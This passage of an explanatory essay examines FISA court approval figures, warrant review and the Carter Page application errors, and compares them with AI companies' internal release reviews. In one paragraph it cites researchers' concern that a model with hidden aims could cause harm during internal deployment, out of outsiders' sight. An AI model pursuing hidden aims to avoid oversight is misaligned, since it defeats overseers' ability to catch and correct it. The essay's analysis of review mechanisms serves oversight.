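# Surveillance warrant oversight and what it implies for internal review of AI deployment decisions

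## How warrant review and AI release review work

Warrant oversight requires investigators to get someone else's permission before they tap a phone, read private messages or search a home in secret. In the United States, national security requests of this kind go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress created in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The court meets in private, usually hears only from the government, and by the most quoted count approves more than 99 percent of requests. More recently, companies that build advanced AI models have adopted similarly structured reviews. Before a model reaches the public, staff test it for dangerous abilities, write up the results and ask a committee or an executive for permission to release it.

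A reviewer who approves almost every request may be failing at the job, or applicants may know the standard and bring only requests that meet it. Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) makes the case for the second explanation. A request takes staff time, and losing is somewhat embarrassing for an agency whose lawyers will meet the same judges again. An agency that has filed tens of thousands of requests can predict fairly well how the judges will rule on the next one. In doubtful cases, the judges also indicate how they mean to rule before the government files its final version. Under those conditions, we would expect an agency to drop its losing requests before anyone counts them, a selection effect that raises the approval rate.

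Clarke concluded from this only that the approval rate alone is poor evidence of neglect. He conceded that other one-sided proceedings with equally lopsided results might be rubber stamps too. A diligent court with careful applicants and an idle court with careless ones could both approve 99 requests in 100, so telling them apart requires looking at how the review works.

### A surveillance request from start to finish

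The Chief Justice of the United States picks the FISC's eleven members from among federal trial judges, for terms of up to seven years. They serve part-time and take turns working week-long shifts in Washington. Most of their cases are requests to monitor a particular target's communications or search the target's property.

A typical request starts when an FBI agent fills in a form giving the facts about the target and the reason for using FISA. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), supervisors and lawyers in the field office approve the form, then unit and section chiefs at headquarters, then lawyers in the FBI's general counsel's office. A lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division then questions the agent further and drafts the application.

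The agent must also build a "Woods File", which holds a supporting document for every factual statement in the application. The agent signs a form affirming each fact, and a supervisor signs to confirm that the file supports them all (Horowitz, 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). The FBI adopted this procedure in 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications.

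Few outsiders see a finished application. Klein (2021), in *Chairman's White Paper*, describes nineteen that he read as chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. All came from counterterrorism cases. Each described the target's conduct in detail, gave a history of the terrorist group (apparently reused from one application to the next) and listed the places or accounts that the FBI wanted to monitor. Klein found the applications informative but repetitive, and wrote that he could judge the relative importance of each fact only after very close reading. A one-page summary accompanies the application through the chain of approvals and to the court, though at the time of his review it was not part of the sworn document.

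The facts must establish probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that something is true. This requires more than a hunch but much less than proof at trial. An ordinary search warrant requires probable cause of a crime. FISA requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power (a category that includes international terrorist groups) or an agent of one, and that the target uses or is about to use the phone or account in question. Patel and Koreh, in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, note a stricter test for citizens and permanent residents: their activities must at least possibly involve a crime, and constitutionally protected activity such as speech cannot be the only basis. James Carr, a former FISA court judge, has attributed the court's high approval rate to this low standard. Clarke was sceptical because other kinds of one-sided proceedings have similar approval rates.

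Except in emergencies, the government must send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. According to the court, its staff withhold the duty judge's name until the close of business on the preceding Friday, after the drafts are in, so that the government cannot choose a friendly judge. A court staff lawyer reads the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that identifies any weaknesses.

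The judge then makes a preliminary decision to approve the application without a hearing, ask for more facts, impose conditions, hold a hearing, bring in an outside lawyer, or refuse some or all of the request. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that a staff lawyer tells the government which way the judge is leaning, and that the government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing to contest the judge's conditions, file the application unchanged, or abandon it. A request abandoned at this point never becomes a final application, which matters a great deal when interpreting the approval figures.

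In the final application, an FBI supervisor verifies the facts under penalty of perjury. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to obtain foreign intelligence and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or a designated deputy approves the application. These senior officials sign after the judge has reacted to the draft, so the version they sign has usually had its problems fixed.

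A judge who is satisfied signs an order, sometimes for a shorter period than the government wanted or with extra reporting duties. A judge who refuses must give written reasons. An order against a US citizen or resident lasts up to 90 days, after which the government must apply again, often to a different judge. The court keeps the staff analysis and the earlier judge's notes for the renewal. If the government later discovers that it misstated a material fact or went beyond the order, the court's rules require it to report this immediately.

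Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the agencies pick up some Americans' messages along the way. The judge reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling the data, usually from a draft that arrives about a month ahead, but does not rule on each target. The FBI can then search the stored messages for a particular American's name or phone number, which is called a US-person query. The FBI checks these searches first, and lawyers from its parent body, the Justice Department, later review whether it followed the court-approved search rules. These lawyers visited about 25 to 30 FBI field offices a year, according to the United States' *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020). Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the law expired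 in June 2026, but that existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027.

### An AI release from start to finish

No judge rules on the release of an AI model in this way. The larger developers have each written a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. The framework usually creates a release gate, which means the model can't be released until named people have reviewed the evidence and agreed. The details vary between companies, but the sequence is broadly as follows.

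Once a model is fully or nearly trained, a team inside the company runs capability tests to find out what it could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. For example, the team may test whether it could help someone with modest training make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into a computer network without human help. Testers often use a version that does not refuse requests, since the aim is to measure what the model is able to do.

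If the results approach a threshold in the framework, the company tests its safeguards next. Specialists try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse, and other staff check how well the company protects the model from theft. The teams then write a report, the counterpart of a warrant application, in which they compare the results with the framework and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies often publish a shortened version when they release the model.

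A group of senior staff, typically from safety research, security, legal and product teams, reads the report and makes a recommendation. An executive, often the chief executive, decides. A committee of the board of directors may also receive the report, and its powers range from a right to be told of the decision to a right to stop it. The possible outcomes resemble a judge's: release, release with conditions such as a limited first group of customers, more testing, or delay. A team that hears early of a likely objection can fix the problem before the formal meeting, as the Justice Department does with a draft. Formal refusals are therefore probably rare at both well-run and badly run companies.

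A review before public release can also come too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper notes that companies use their most advanced models internally first, for example to write code or help with AI research. Stix and colleagues worry that a model with hidden aims could do harm at this stage, before release and out of outsiders' sight. In April 2025 they judged that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, while acknowledging that little public information existed about it. They proposed that companies set up two internal bodies, a board to oversee decisions on internal use and a team to supervise that use from day to day.

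### Three kinds of reviewer

Self-review is review by people who answer to the same leadership as those asking for approval. Examples include the FBI supervisor who checks a Woods File, the FBI staff who check the bureau's searches of Section 702 data, and the safety committees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. A board committee is a harder case, since directors oversee the chief executive and do not report to him or her. It still counts as self-review because directors hold their seats through the company.

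A reviewer is independent if the applicant cannot appoint, pay or dismiss its members. Most independent reviewers of surveillance hear only the applicant's side. This is true of the FISC in ordinary cases, of judges who approve wiretaps in American criminal investigations, and mostly of the bodies that approve surveillance in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada. Suspects cannot take part because they would then learn of the surveillance. Some members of Congress objected to this arrangement in 1978. Representative George Danielson asked who would be "the counter-advocate" when the executive came to court, and answered that there was none. Patel and Koreh report that most of his colleagues were reassured by the similarity to ordinary search warrants, which judges also grant after hearing one side. But the target of an ordinary warrant eventually learns of it and can challenge it, while the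 target of a FISA order usually never finds out.

Few reviewers in this field are independent and also hear an opponent. The FISC does both when a company contests an order to hand over data. Yahoo did so in 2007 and lost. In 2022 another company, whose name remains secret, filed a challenge, and the court changed the government's demand in the company's favour. Since 2015 the court has also had to appoint an amicus in cases that raise a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. The amicus is an outside lawyer who gives the court arguments other than the government's, but who has no client and is at best a partial opponent. The court says most requests outside Section 702 depend on the facts about one target and do not call for an amicus.

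A review can also have either independence or opposition without the other. Klein suggested that the FBI and the Justice Department set up internal red teams to argue against their most sensitive applications before those go to court. This would be self-review with an opponent, and an AI company could do the same. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, are less independent than a court. The company cannot dismiss their staff, but it decides whether to give them access, and their verdict does not stop a release.

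The most relevant comparison here is with the FBI checking its own searches, because an AI company's safety committee also reviews its own organization's decisions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), by contrast, is an outside body that hears only the government's side.

### Seven questions about any reviewer

How much an approval is worth depends on the particulars of the review. Seven questions bring them out.

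1. What must the applicant submit? The FISC requires a sworn application, and the government is supposed to include facts that weaken its case. An AI safety committee sees what the company's own framework calls for.

2. Who supplies the facts? Both the court and the safety committee depend heavily on the applicant. The United States told the FISC in its 2020 response that drafting "relies on the candidness of the agent". A Justice Department lawyer cannot pass on what the agent has kept back, and the judge is one step further away.

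3. Does anyone argue the other side? An opponent's absence probably does most damage where the facts are in doubt, because a judge can research the law unaided but cannot interview the FBI's sources.

4. Does a refusal bind? The government may appeal a FISC refusal to a higher court, but must otherwise accept it. Nobody is normally in a position to appeal an approval. Inside a company, a committee's "no" may be only advice to an executive who is free to overrule it.

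5. Does anyone audit approved cases afterwards? Justice Department lawyers checked 395 FISA applications for accuracy between 2015 and 2018, according to Klein, while the court was approving more than 500 a year against US persons alone. FBI offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would pick, Horowitz found, and had time to gather documents. Those checks did not look for missing facts; the department began to do that in 2020.

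6. Does anyone publish counts, and of what? The Attorney General's yearly figures for the FISC have generally started from final applications. The federal courts' administrative office starts from drafts, and so picks up refusals and changes that the Attorney General's figures miss.

7. Who can abolish or weaken the reviewer? Congress can rewrite the FISC's powers, and has done so several times, but the FBI cannot. The leadership of an AI company can usually amend its own safety framework or replace the members of its safety committee, including in the weeks before a release that the committee might oppose.

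## The US surveillance court's approval figures, 1979 to 2025

Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies brought 33,900 requests to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), and its judges denied eleven. Clarke puts the approval rate at 99.97 percent and notes that critics almost always take it as proof that the court is not doing its job.

An approval rate depends on what counts as a request. The Justice Department counts only final applications, and until 2015 its figures were the only regular public ones. The courts' figures also include the drafts the government abandoned after learning the judge would not grant them.

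| Period | Final applications (Justice Department) | Refused | Applications including abandoned drafts (courts) | Refused in whole or part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2012 | 33,900 | 11 | no figures | no figures |
| 2016 | 1,477 | 0 | 1,485 | 34 (2.3%) |
| 2017 | 1,349 | 0 | 1,372 | 71 (5.2%) |
| 2025 | 254 | 0 of the 250 seeking surveillance | 257 | 18 (7.0%) |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, gives yearly figures in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*. Applications grew from 319 in 1980 to 1,228 in 2002, with no recorded refusals in that period, and peaked at 2,371 in 2007. EPIC's notes describe three applications that the court did not approve as written but that were not counted as refusals. In 1997 a judge invited the government to amend an application, and the government moved to withdraw it instead. In 2002 the court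 approved two applications only in modified form. The government treated these decisions as partial denials, appealed and won.

### Two ways of counting

News sites reported record numbers of denials for 2016 and again for 2017. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, in *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018), cautioned that much of the increase might come from a change in the counting method. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed in June 2015 partly in response to Edward Snowden's disclosures, requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish yearly figures. The office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* now covers every year from 2015. The Justice Department still reports separately.

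For 2016, the department reported 1,477 final applications and no denials, while the courts' office reported 1,485 applications, with eight denied in full and 26 in part. The totals differ by eight because the government never turned the eight fully denied drafts into final applications. The department has no category for partial denials and seems to have recorded those as modifications.

The apparent jump from almost no refusals to 34 is therefore poor evidence that the judges became stricter in 2016, though there may have been some real change around that time. The department's count of modifications, which still used the old method, rose from 19 in 2014 to 80 in 2015, 112 in 2016 and 154 in 2017. On the courts' count, refusals rose from 34 in 2016 to 71 in 2017, even though the method stayed the same and applications fell. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought it plausible that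 judges were responding to public criticism, but considered two full years of data too few to tell.

The institute also suspected that some recorded denials were not refusals. It expected the courts' office to record a denial when the government abandoned a draft because the foreign target had left the United States. But the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an abandoned draft as a denial only if the government dropped it after hearing that the court would not grant it as proposed. A target's departure could therefore inflate the figure only where a judge had already objected. Neither tally includes drafts that the government drops for its own reasons or requests that FBI or Justice Department lawyers stop before they reach the court.

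### Changes short of refusal

Judges change far more orders than they refuse. The courts count an order as modified when their review leads to a substantive change from what the government asked for. The judge may shorten the surveillance, add or alter a reporting requirement, or change the description of the target, the phone line or the property. Changes to the rules on what the agency may keep and share about Americans also count.

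This definition excludes two common outcomes. If a judge approves some targets or accounts and rejects others, the office records a partial denial. If the judge asks for more evidence, the government supplies it, and the order itself doesn't change, the office records the order as granted. Some orders "granted as asked" therefore followed applications that the judge had questioned and the government had rewritten.

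Judge Walton gave the first public measure of this back-and-forth in an October 2013 letter to Congress. *More FISC Details* (Wakeman, 2013) reports his main finding, that 24.4 percent of all matters the government submitted from July to September 2013 underwent substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The figure excludes corrections of typing errors. For all of 2013, EPIC's table, which then relied on Justice Department figures, lists 34 modifications among 1,588 surveillance applications, or about 2 percent.

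Walton's measure was broader than the later definition of a modification because it included changes to the government's information as well as to the orders. It also covered only three months, and he told Congress the court would keep collecting data to see whether the quarter was typical. The courts' later reports suggest it was. Judges modified or refused 23 percent of surveillance and search applications in 2016 and 31 percent in 2017, even without counting cases where the government only added facts.

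James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021, said at a privacy conference in March 2026 that the share of modified applications was about 20 percent. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reported that, according to Boasberg, judges ask questions such as how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer, and how it knows that a suspicious contact was not innocent. Both questions test whether the stated facts support the request, but neither would reveal that a stated fact was false.

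### The figures from 2017 to 2025

The table below covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, using the courts' method of counting.

| Year | Applications | Granted as asked | Modified | Refused in whole or part | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 71 | 5.2% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 67 | 5.9% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 53 | 6.1% |
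| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 34 | 7.0% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 23 | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 23 | 7.1% |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 71 | 14 | 4.3% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 4.9% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 18 | 7.0% |

The figures for 2017 to 2019 and 2022 to 2024 are each the sum of three lines in the yearly reports of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from EPIC, and those for 2025 come from a Justice Department letter that quotes the Administrative Office. The court left one application undecided at the end of 2023 and one at the end of 2024.

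Two inconsistencies in the sources can mislead anyone who reuses these numbers. From 2022, EPIC's table includes other kinds of request in its total, so it shows 358 applications for 2022 where the comparable figure is 324. The courts' 2018 report puts the number of orders granted at 985. Its cover letter gives 1,318 as the number granted without changes, but that is the number of applications of all kinds that the court received.

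A letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025. The government filed 254 final applications, 250 of them for electronic surveillance. It withdrew none of those 250, and the court approved them all, modifying eight. The courts counted 257 applications, of which judges granted 157 as asked, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

The approval rate for 2025 can therefore correctly be given as 100 percent (surveillance requests in final applications), 98.8 percent (everything except full denials), 93 percent (everything except full and partial denials) or 61 percent (only orders granted as asked). The difference between the two counts of modifications, eight and 82, also means that judges made nearly all their changes at the draft stage.

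With so few applications, a handful of decisions can move the share refused by a percentage point or two. The rise from 4.9 percent in 2024 to 7.0 percent in 2025 reflects three more refusals and 51 fewer applications, and could easily be chance. The rise in modifications, from 21 percent of applications in 2024 to 32 percent in 2025, is less likely to be chance, and the 2025 share is the highest in the table. A 2024 law that set guidelines for how the court's staff lawyers review applications may have contributed, though staff lawyers had already been reviewing them for years.

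### Why applications fell by four fifths

Applications fell by 81 percent between 2017 and 2025, and the government has not given a specific reason. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists only general causes in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). They include shifting priorities, world events, new technology and changes in how targets behave. ODNI adds that it often cannot explain a change without revealing sensitive information.

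One likely cause of the decline is the scandal over the surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported serious errors in the applications to monitor him, and the FBI and the department then added checks. Applications fell from 863 in 2019 to 489 in 2020, the steepest one-year drop. But they had already fallen 37 percent between 2017 and 2019, before the report, though the Page surveillance was a public controversy by 2018.

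The pandemic also arrived in 2020, and ODNI believes it helped cause that year's dip in the number of foreigners monitored under Section 702. That number then rose every year, to 349,823 in 2025, while FISC applications never recovered. The pandemic may explain part of the 2020 fall in applications, but not why they stayed low.

Agencies may also have come to rely more on Section 702, which does not require a judge to approve each target. A similar shift probably happened after Congress created Section 702 in 2008. Applications fell from 2,371 in 2007 to 1,376 in 2009. But Section 702 allows agencies to target only foreigners outside the United States, so it cannot directly replace an order to monitor someone inside the country.

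There is also evidence that the government monitored fewer people under individual orders, and did not just file less paperwork for the same surveillance. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) put the number of people targeted for electronic surveillance in 2017 at between 1,000 and 1,499. For 2025, it gave a range of 500 to 999.

The most recent drop looks different because agencies seem to have covered more people with each order. ODNI counted 342 orders based on probable cause in 2024 and 278 in 2025, including orders for Americans abroad, but the estimated number of targets rose slightly, from 602 to 606. The 2024 law also made applications more laborious by requiring applicants to certify that each one is accurate and complete, and to include known facts that might clear the target. The extra work could have encouraged agencies to file fewer, larger applications, but it cannot explain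 the earlier fall, since most of the decline had happened by 2021.

The share of requests refused stayed between about 4 and 7 percent as the volume fell. If agencies had mainly given up their weaker requests, we would expect that share to fall too. Perhaps agencies cut strong and weak requests alike, or perhaps the requests improved while the judges became stricter. We cannot tell which from the published figures, because nobody outside the government knows which requests the agencies considered and dropped.

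### Clarke's selection argument

Clarke's explanation for the high approval rate begins with the premises that a request takes a lot of work to prepare and that an agency that has made 33,900 of them can predict the ruling. To support the first premise, he cited the Justice Department's complaint that preparing court submissions diverts scarce intelligence experts.

He then considered the requests an agency holds back. In ordinary lawsuits, two sides who both foresee the result have reason to settle and save the expense of a trial, so the cases that reach a judge tend to be uncertain. An agency seeking a surveillance order has nobody to settle with, so it files the requests it expects to win and drops the rest.

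This does not fully explain a 99.97 percent approval rate. A request with an 80 or 90 percent chance of success would still be worth filing, and many such requests would lower the average. Clarke's explanation was that the judge reacts early to a draft, so an agency with a doubtful request learns either how to fix it or that it will fail. Few uncertain requests are left by the time the Justice Department counts final applications.

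If he is right, other one-sided proceedings should have similar approval rates. State and federal agencies made 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and judges approved 99.93 percent. In the year to September 2008, federal judges approved 760 of 763 requests for "delayed-notice" warrants, which let investigators search a place and tell the owner later. These judges were more politically mixed than those on the FISC, most of whom Republican presidents had appointed. Clarke took the similar rates as a reason to doubt that party loyalty explained the FISC's record.

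Clarke's figures for other one-sided requests are lower. Connecticut judges approved 90 percent of emergency requests for domestic abuse restraining orders, and the US patent office granted 92 percent of requests to re-examine a patent. Clarke took these rates as modest support for his argument, since they are still lopsided. They also fit his point about prediction, because someone seeking a restraining order has usually never done so before and does not get a judge's private reaction to a draft first.

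Clarke expected that adding an occasional outside advocate would barely change the approval rate. The Justice Department later reported no denials of final applications in 2016 or 2017 and no denials of surveillance requests in 2025, which supports his prediction.

### Objections to the argument

The wiretap comparison shows that high approval rates are common where judges hear only one side, but not that careful selection by applicants causes them, since wiretap judges might also be approving whatever they receive. Clarke replied that critics should then object to one-sided hearings in general.

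A more serious difficulty is that agencies have reason to drop only the requests whose problems they expect a judge to notice. If an agent left out a fact, perhaps without realising that it mattered, the judge will probably never learn of it, and the agency has no reason to expect a refusal. Selection can therefore remove requests that look weak on paper but leave in requests that look strong because of their errors. Most of the errors that auditors later found in approved FISC applications were of this sort, and a judge could miss them even when reading every page carefully.

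The courts' newer figures also complicate Clarke's claim that the government knows from long experience what the court will accept. In 2025 judges modified or refused 39 percent of applications. Either the government predicts the judges' decisions less well than he supposed, or it is not much concerned about a refusal at the draft stage, when it can still revise the request and the Justice Department's count will not include the refusal. The figures fit better with his account of how drafts filter out doubtful requests.

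Clarke noted that ordinary wiretaps also face a later check that most FISC orders do not. Prosecutors usually use the recordings at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude them. An officer who expects a defence lawyer to examine the application has a reason to be careful that does not depend on the approving judge. According to ODNI, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it meant to use certain FISA information. Applicants in the two systems could therefore take different amounts of care even though their approval rates are nearly identical.

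### How ordinary judges review search warrants

Well over half of US states now have electronic systems that let an officer apply for an ordinary search warrant from anywhere with a phone signal. *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the trouble of seeing a judge used to discourage police from bringing weak requests. By Clarke's reasoning, police should bring more weak requests when applying is easier, and an attentive judge should then refuse more of them.

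Utah's warrant system records when a judge opens and decides each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these records to study more than 33,000 applications from a three-year period, and is the largest quantitative study of warrants so far. Judges approved 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes. Judges opened, reviewed and approved one in ten warrants within 60 seconds.

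The researchers concluded that judges probably did not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full. A short review could mean that the warrant was short and simple, so the researchers used the full text of each officer's sworn statement to account for length and complexity. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found cases in which the review had clearly failed.

The electronic system is unlikely to be the whole explanation. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study whose researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings in person and recorded a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. They also cite press reports that the judge who approved the search of Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, where police shot and killed her in 2020, signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes. Evidence on the subject is thin, since de Figueiredo and colleagues knew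 of only four earlier empirical studies of warrant applications and review in 45 years.

A court's overall approval rate does not show how closely it reviews applications. Utah judges eventually approved 98 percent of applications, after a typical review of three minutes. The FISC approved 98.8 percent in whole or in part in 2025, but there a staff lawyer writes an analysis of each application and the judge normally has about a week. The two courts differ much more in the share they approve without changes, which was 93 percent on first submission in Utah and 61 percent at the FISC in 2025. This comparison is rough, because the two systems record changes differently and FISC applications are longer and more complicated, but FISC judges clearly intervene more often.

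### A strict court and a lax court

A made-up example shows how far the approval rate can mislead. Suppose an agency wants to make 100 requests and knows which 20 of them do not meet the legal standard. Suppose also that judges approve every request that does meet it.

A strict court catches 90 percent of the unsound requests it sees. The agency knows this, so it files its 80 sound requests but only one of its 20 unsound ones. A lax court catches 5 percent, so the agency files everything. The last row of the table shows the number of wrongful approvals, which the court would have refused if it had known the facts or applied the standard correctly.

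| | Strict court | Lax court |
|---|---|---|
| Requests filed | 81 | 100 |
| Unsound requests among them | 1 | 20 |
| Expected refusals | 0.9 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Expected wrongful approvals | 0.1 | 19 |

The approval rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, while the lax court makes 190 times as many wrongful approvals. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. Let U be the number of unsound requests filed, c the share of them that the court catches, and N the total number filed. Then:

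- share refused = cU / N
- wrongful approvals = (1 − c)U

Refusals are rare when cU is small, either because agencies file few bad requests (a small U) or because the court seldom catches them (a small c). Wrongful approvals are few in the first case but many in the second, and an outsider who knows only the share refused cannot tell which case applies.

Most of the strict court's benefit comes from requests the agency decides not to file. If the agency misjudged the court and filed all 100, the court would refuse 18, and its approval rate would drop to 82 percent until the agency learned to hold back. A court that has just become stricter may therefore refuse a larger share of requests at first and then seem to relax, even though its judges remain just as strict. The doubling of FISC refusals between 2016 and 2017 does not seem to fit this pattern, because the share refused did not fall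 back in the years that followed.

The example assumes the agency knows which requests are unsound. If it does not, it cannot hold them back, and the number of wrongful approvals depends on what the judge can find out.

The approval rate alone therefore cannot show how many unsound requests an agency held back, how many it filed, or how many the court approved. An audit of approved requests would distinguish the two courts, because auditors who could recognise an unsound request would find one in about every 800 of the strict court's approvals and one in about every five of the lax court's.

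### Two refusals in 2025

Refusals are rare, but two of them in 2025 became public in some detail.

In the first case, the FBI asked to use a surveillance technique that remains classified. The court denied the application on 28 January 2025 because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place or facility the FBI wanted to monitor. According to ODNI (2025), which released a redacted version of the opinion that July, the application raised new or significant legal questions, and the court had appointed an amicus. The court objected to the technique itself, so rewording the application would probably not have satisfied the judge.

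The court ended 2024 with one surveillance application undecided and ruled on it in 2025. This was probably the application in the published denial, which would explain why the Justice Department counted no denials among that year's final applications.

The other refusal concerned drug trafficking. In April 2024 Congress widened the legal definition of foreign intelligence to include information about the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. The government then asked the court to approve a new category of Section 702 surveillance and the rules for handling the data collected. The court refused on 20 February 2025. Under FISA, information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is *necessary* to a purpose such as national defence, while information about a foreigner need only *relate* to it. According to ODNI (2025), the judge found most of the package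 lawful but objected that the National Security Agency and the CIA had not included the stricter test in their rules for searching, keeping and sharing the data.

The agencies added it, and the court approved the amended request on 9 April, 48 days after the refusal. The government got its new surveillance category, but with a stricter written rule for Americans' information. Only the National Security Agency and the CIA may use the collected material for their own work, though the FBI may give them technical help.

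## Errors found in approved applications: Carter Page and the audits that followed

Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FISC approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign on foreign policy. A different judge granted each one, and the surveillance lasted about eleven months. The Justice Department later conceded that at least two of the four lacked probable cause.

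The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), a watchdog inside the department but outside the FBI, found the errors. Its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) lists 17 significant errors or omissions. Seven were in the first application, and the FBI repeated all seven in each renewal. The other ten appeared in one or more renewals.

### How the FBI made its case

In August 2016 an FBI team investigating possible links between the Trump campaign and Russia wanted to monitor Page, but government lawyers thought the evidence was too thin. On 19 September the team received six reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a Washington research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The team went back to the lawyers the same day.

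Steele reported that Page had met secretly with two influential Russians and had acted as a go-between in a conspiracy between the campaign and the Kremlin. The application relied entirely on Steele for its claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. The FBI had not confirmed Steele's specific allegations about Page when it first used them, and never confirmed them afterward.

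More senior officials read this application than read a typical one. One of them, Stuart Evans of the Justice Department, suspected that Steele's research had a political sponsor and kept asking about it. His questions led the department to add a footnote saying that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. The department's lawyers had no similar reason to ask about most of the other problems.

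### What the judges did not know

One omission concerned Page's relationship with another US agency, which had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI cited his contacts with one of those officers as evidence that he was a Russian agent, but did not tell the court that he had reported those contacts or that an agency employee thought he had described them candidly.

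The FBI had known about this relationship since August 2016. When a Justice Department lawyer asked about it in September, the case agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope". In June 2017, after Page told reporters that he had helped US agencies, the FBI supervisor who was due to swear to the last renewal wanted a definite answer about the relationship. An FBI lawyer obtained an email from the other agency, inserted the words "not a source" and sent the altered version to the supervisor, who relied on it and signed. The FBI lawyer had also forwarded the agency's email to the Justice Department's lawyer, who saw "no need to carry it any further".

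The FBI also omitted that Steele's source had contradicted important parts of his reports. Steele had gathered none of the information first-hand, and in January 2017 the FBI interviewed the person who had supplied it. This source denied, for example, having told Steele in July 2016 that Page had met Igor Sechin, the chairman of the Russian energy company Rosneft. In the last two renewal applications, the FBI wrote only that it had met the source to corroborate Steele's reporting and had found him or her "truthful and cooperative". A judge would probably have taken this as support for Steele, as the Justice Department's own lawyers did when they cited the interview to the court as corroboration in July 2018.

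The FBI also quoted selectively from its secret recording of a conversation between Page and an informant in October 2016. The application included remarks that fitted the FBI's theory but left out Page's denials that he had met either of the two Russians.

A judge could not have found these problems by reading the application more closely, because the missing facts were in FBI files and the memories of FBI staff, and nothing in the text indicated that they were missing. The inspector general's staff examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews to find them. Having a different judge review each application did not help, because all four judges relied on facts from the same FBI investigation.

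DOJ OIG found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had misled anyone on purpose, but it found their explanations unsatisfactory. Some could not remember why they had left facts out, and others had not thought the facts important. DOJ OIG believed that agents may have substituted their own judgment for that of the court and the department's lawyers.

The inspector general did not speculate about how the court would have ruled with accurate information, but the Justice Department told the court that the evidence behind the April and June 2017 renewals was insufficient for probable cause. The department, which had applied for the renewals, thus admitted that both approvals were wrongful. Such admissions are rare in a system where the target usually never learns of the surveillance. Both renewals still count as approvals in the court's statistics.

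### The Woods Procedures as self-review

The FBI's existing safeguard against false statements was self-review under the Woods Procedures. The agent who compiles the Woods File and the supervisor who checks it usually work on the same investigation.

The agent must also ask an informant's FBI handler to approve what the application says about the informant's reliability. The Page team skipped this step. It told the court that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", but most of that reporting was uncorroborated and none of it had been used in a criminal proceeding. His handler later said he would not have approved the wording. Here the procedure would probably have caught the error if the team had followed it.

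The Woods procedures would not have caught some of the other errors. When a statement comes from an informant, the agent only has to show that the informant said it, not that it is true. The procedures also test only the facts in the application, so an agent could leave out everything in the target's favour and still have a complete Woods File.

The supervisor's check was also hard to verify. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the only evidence of the check in most files was a signature. The auditors warned that supervisors who know an investigation well may believe a statement is supportable without confirming it, and recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the file.

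### The audit of 29 applications

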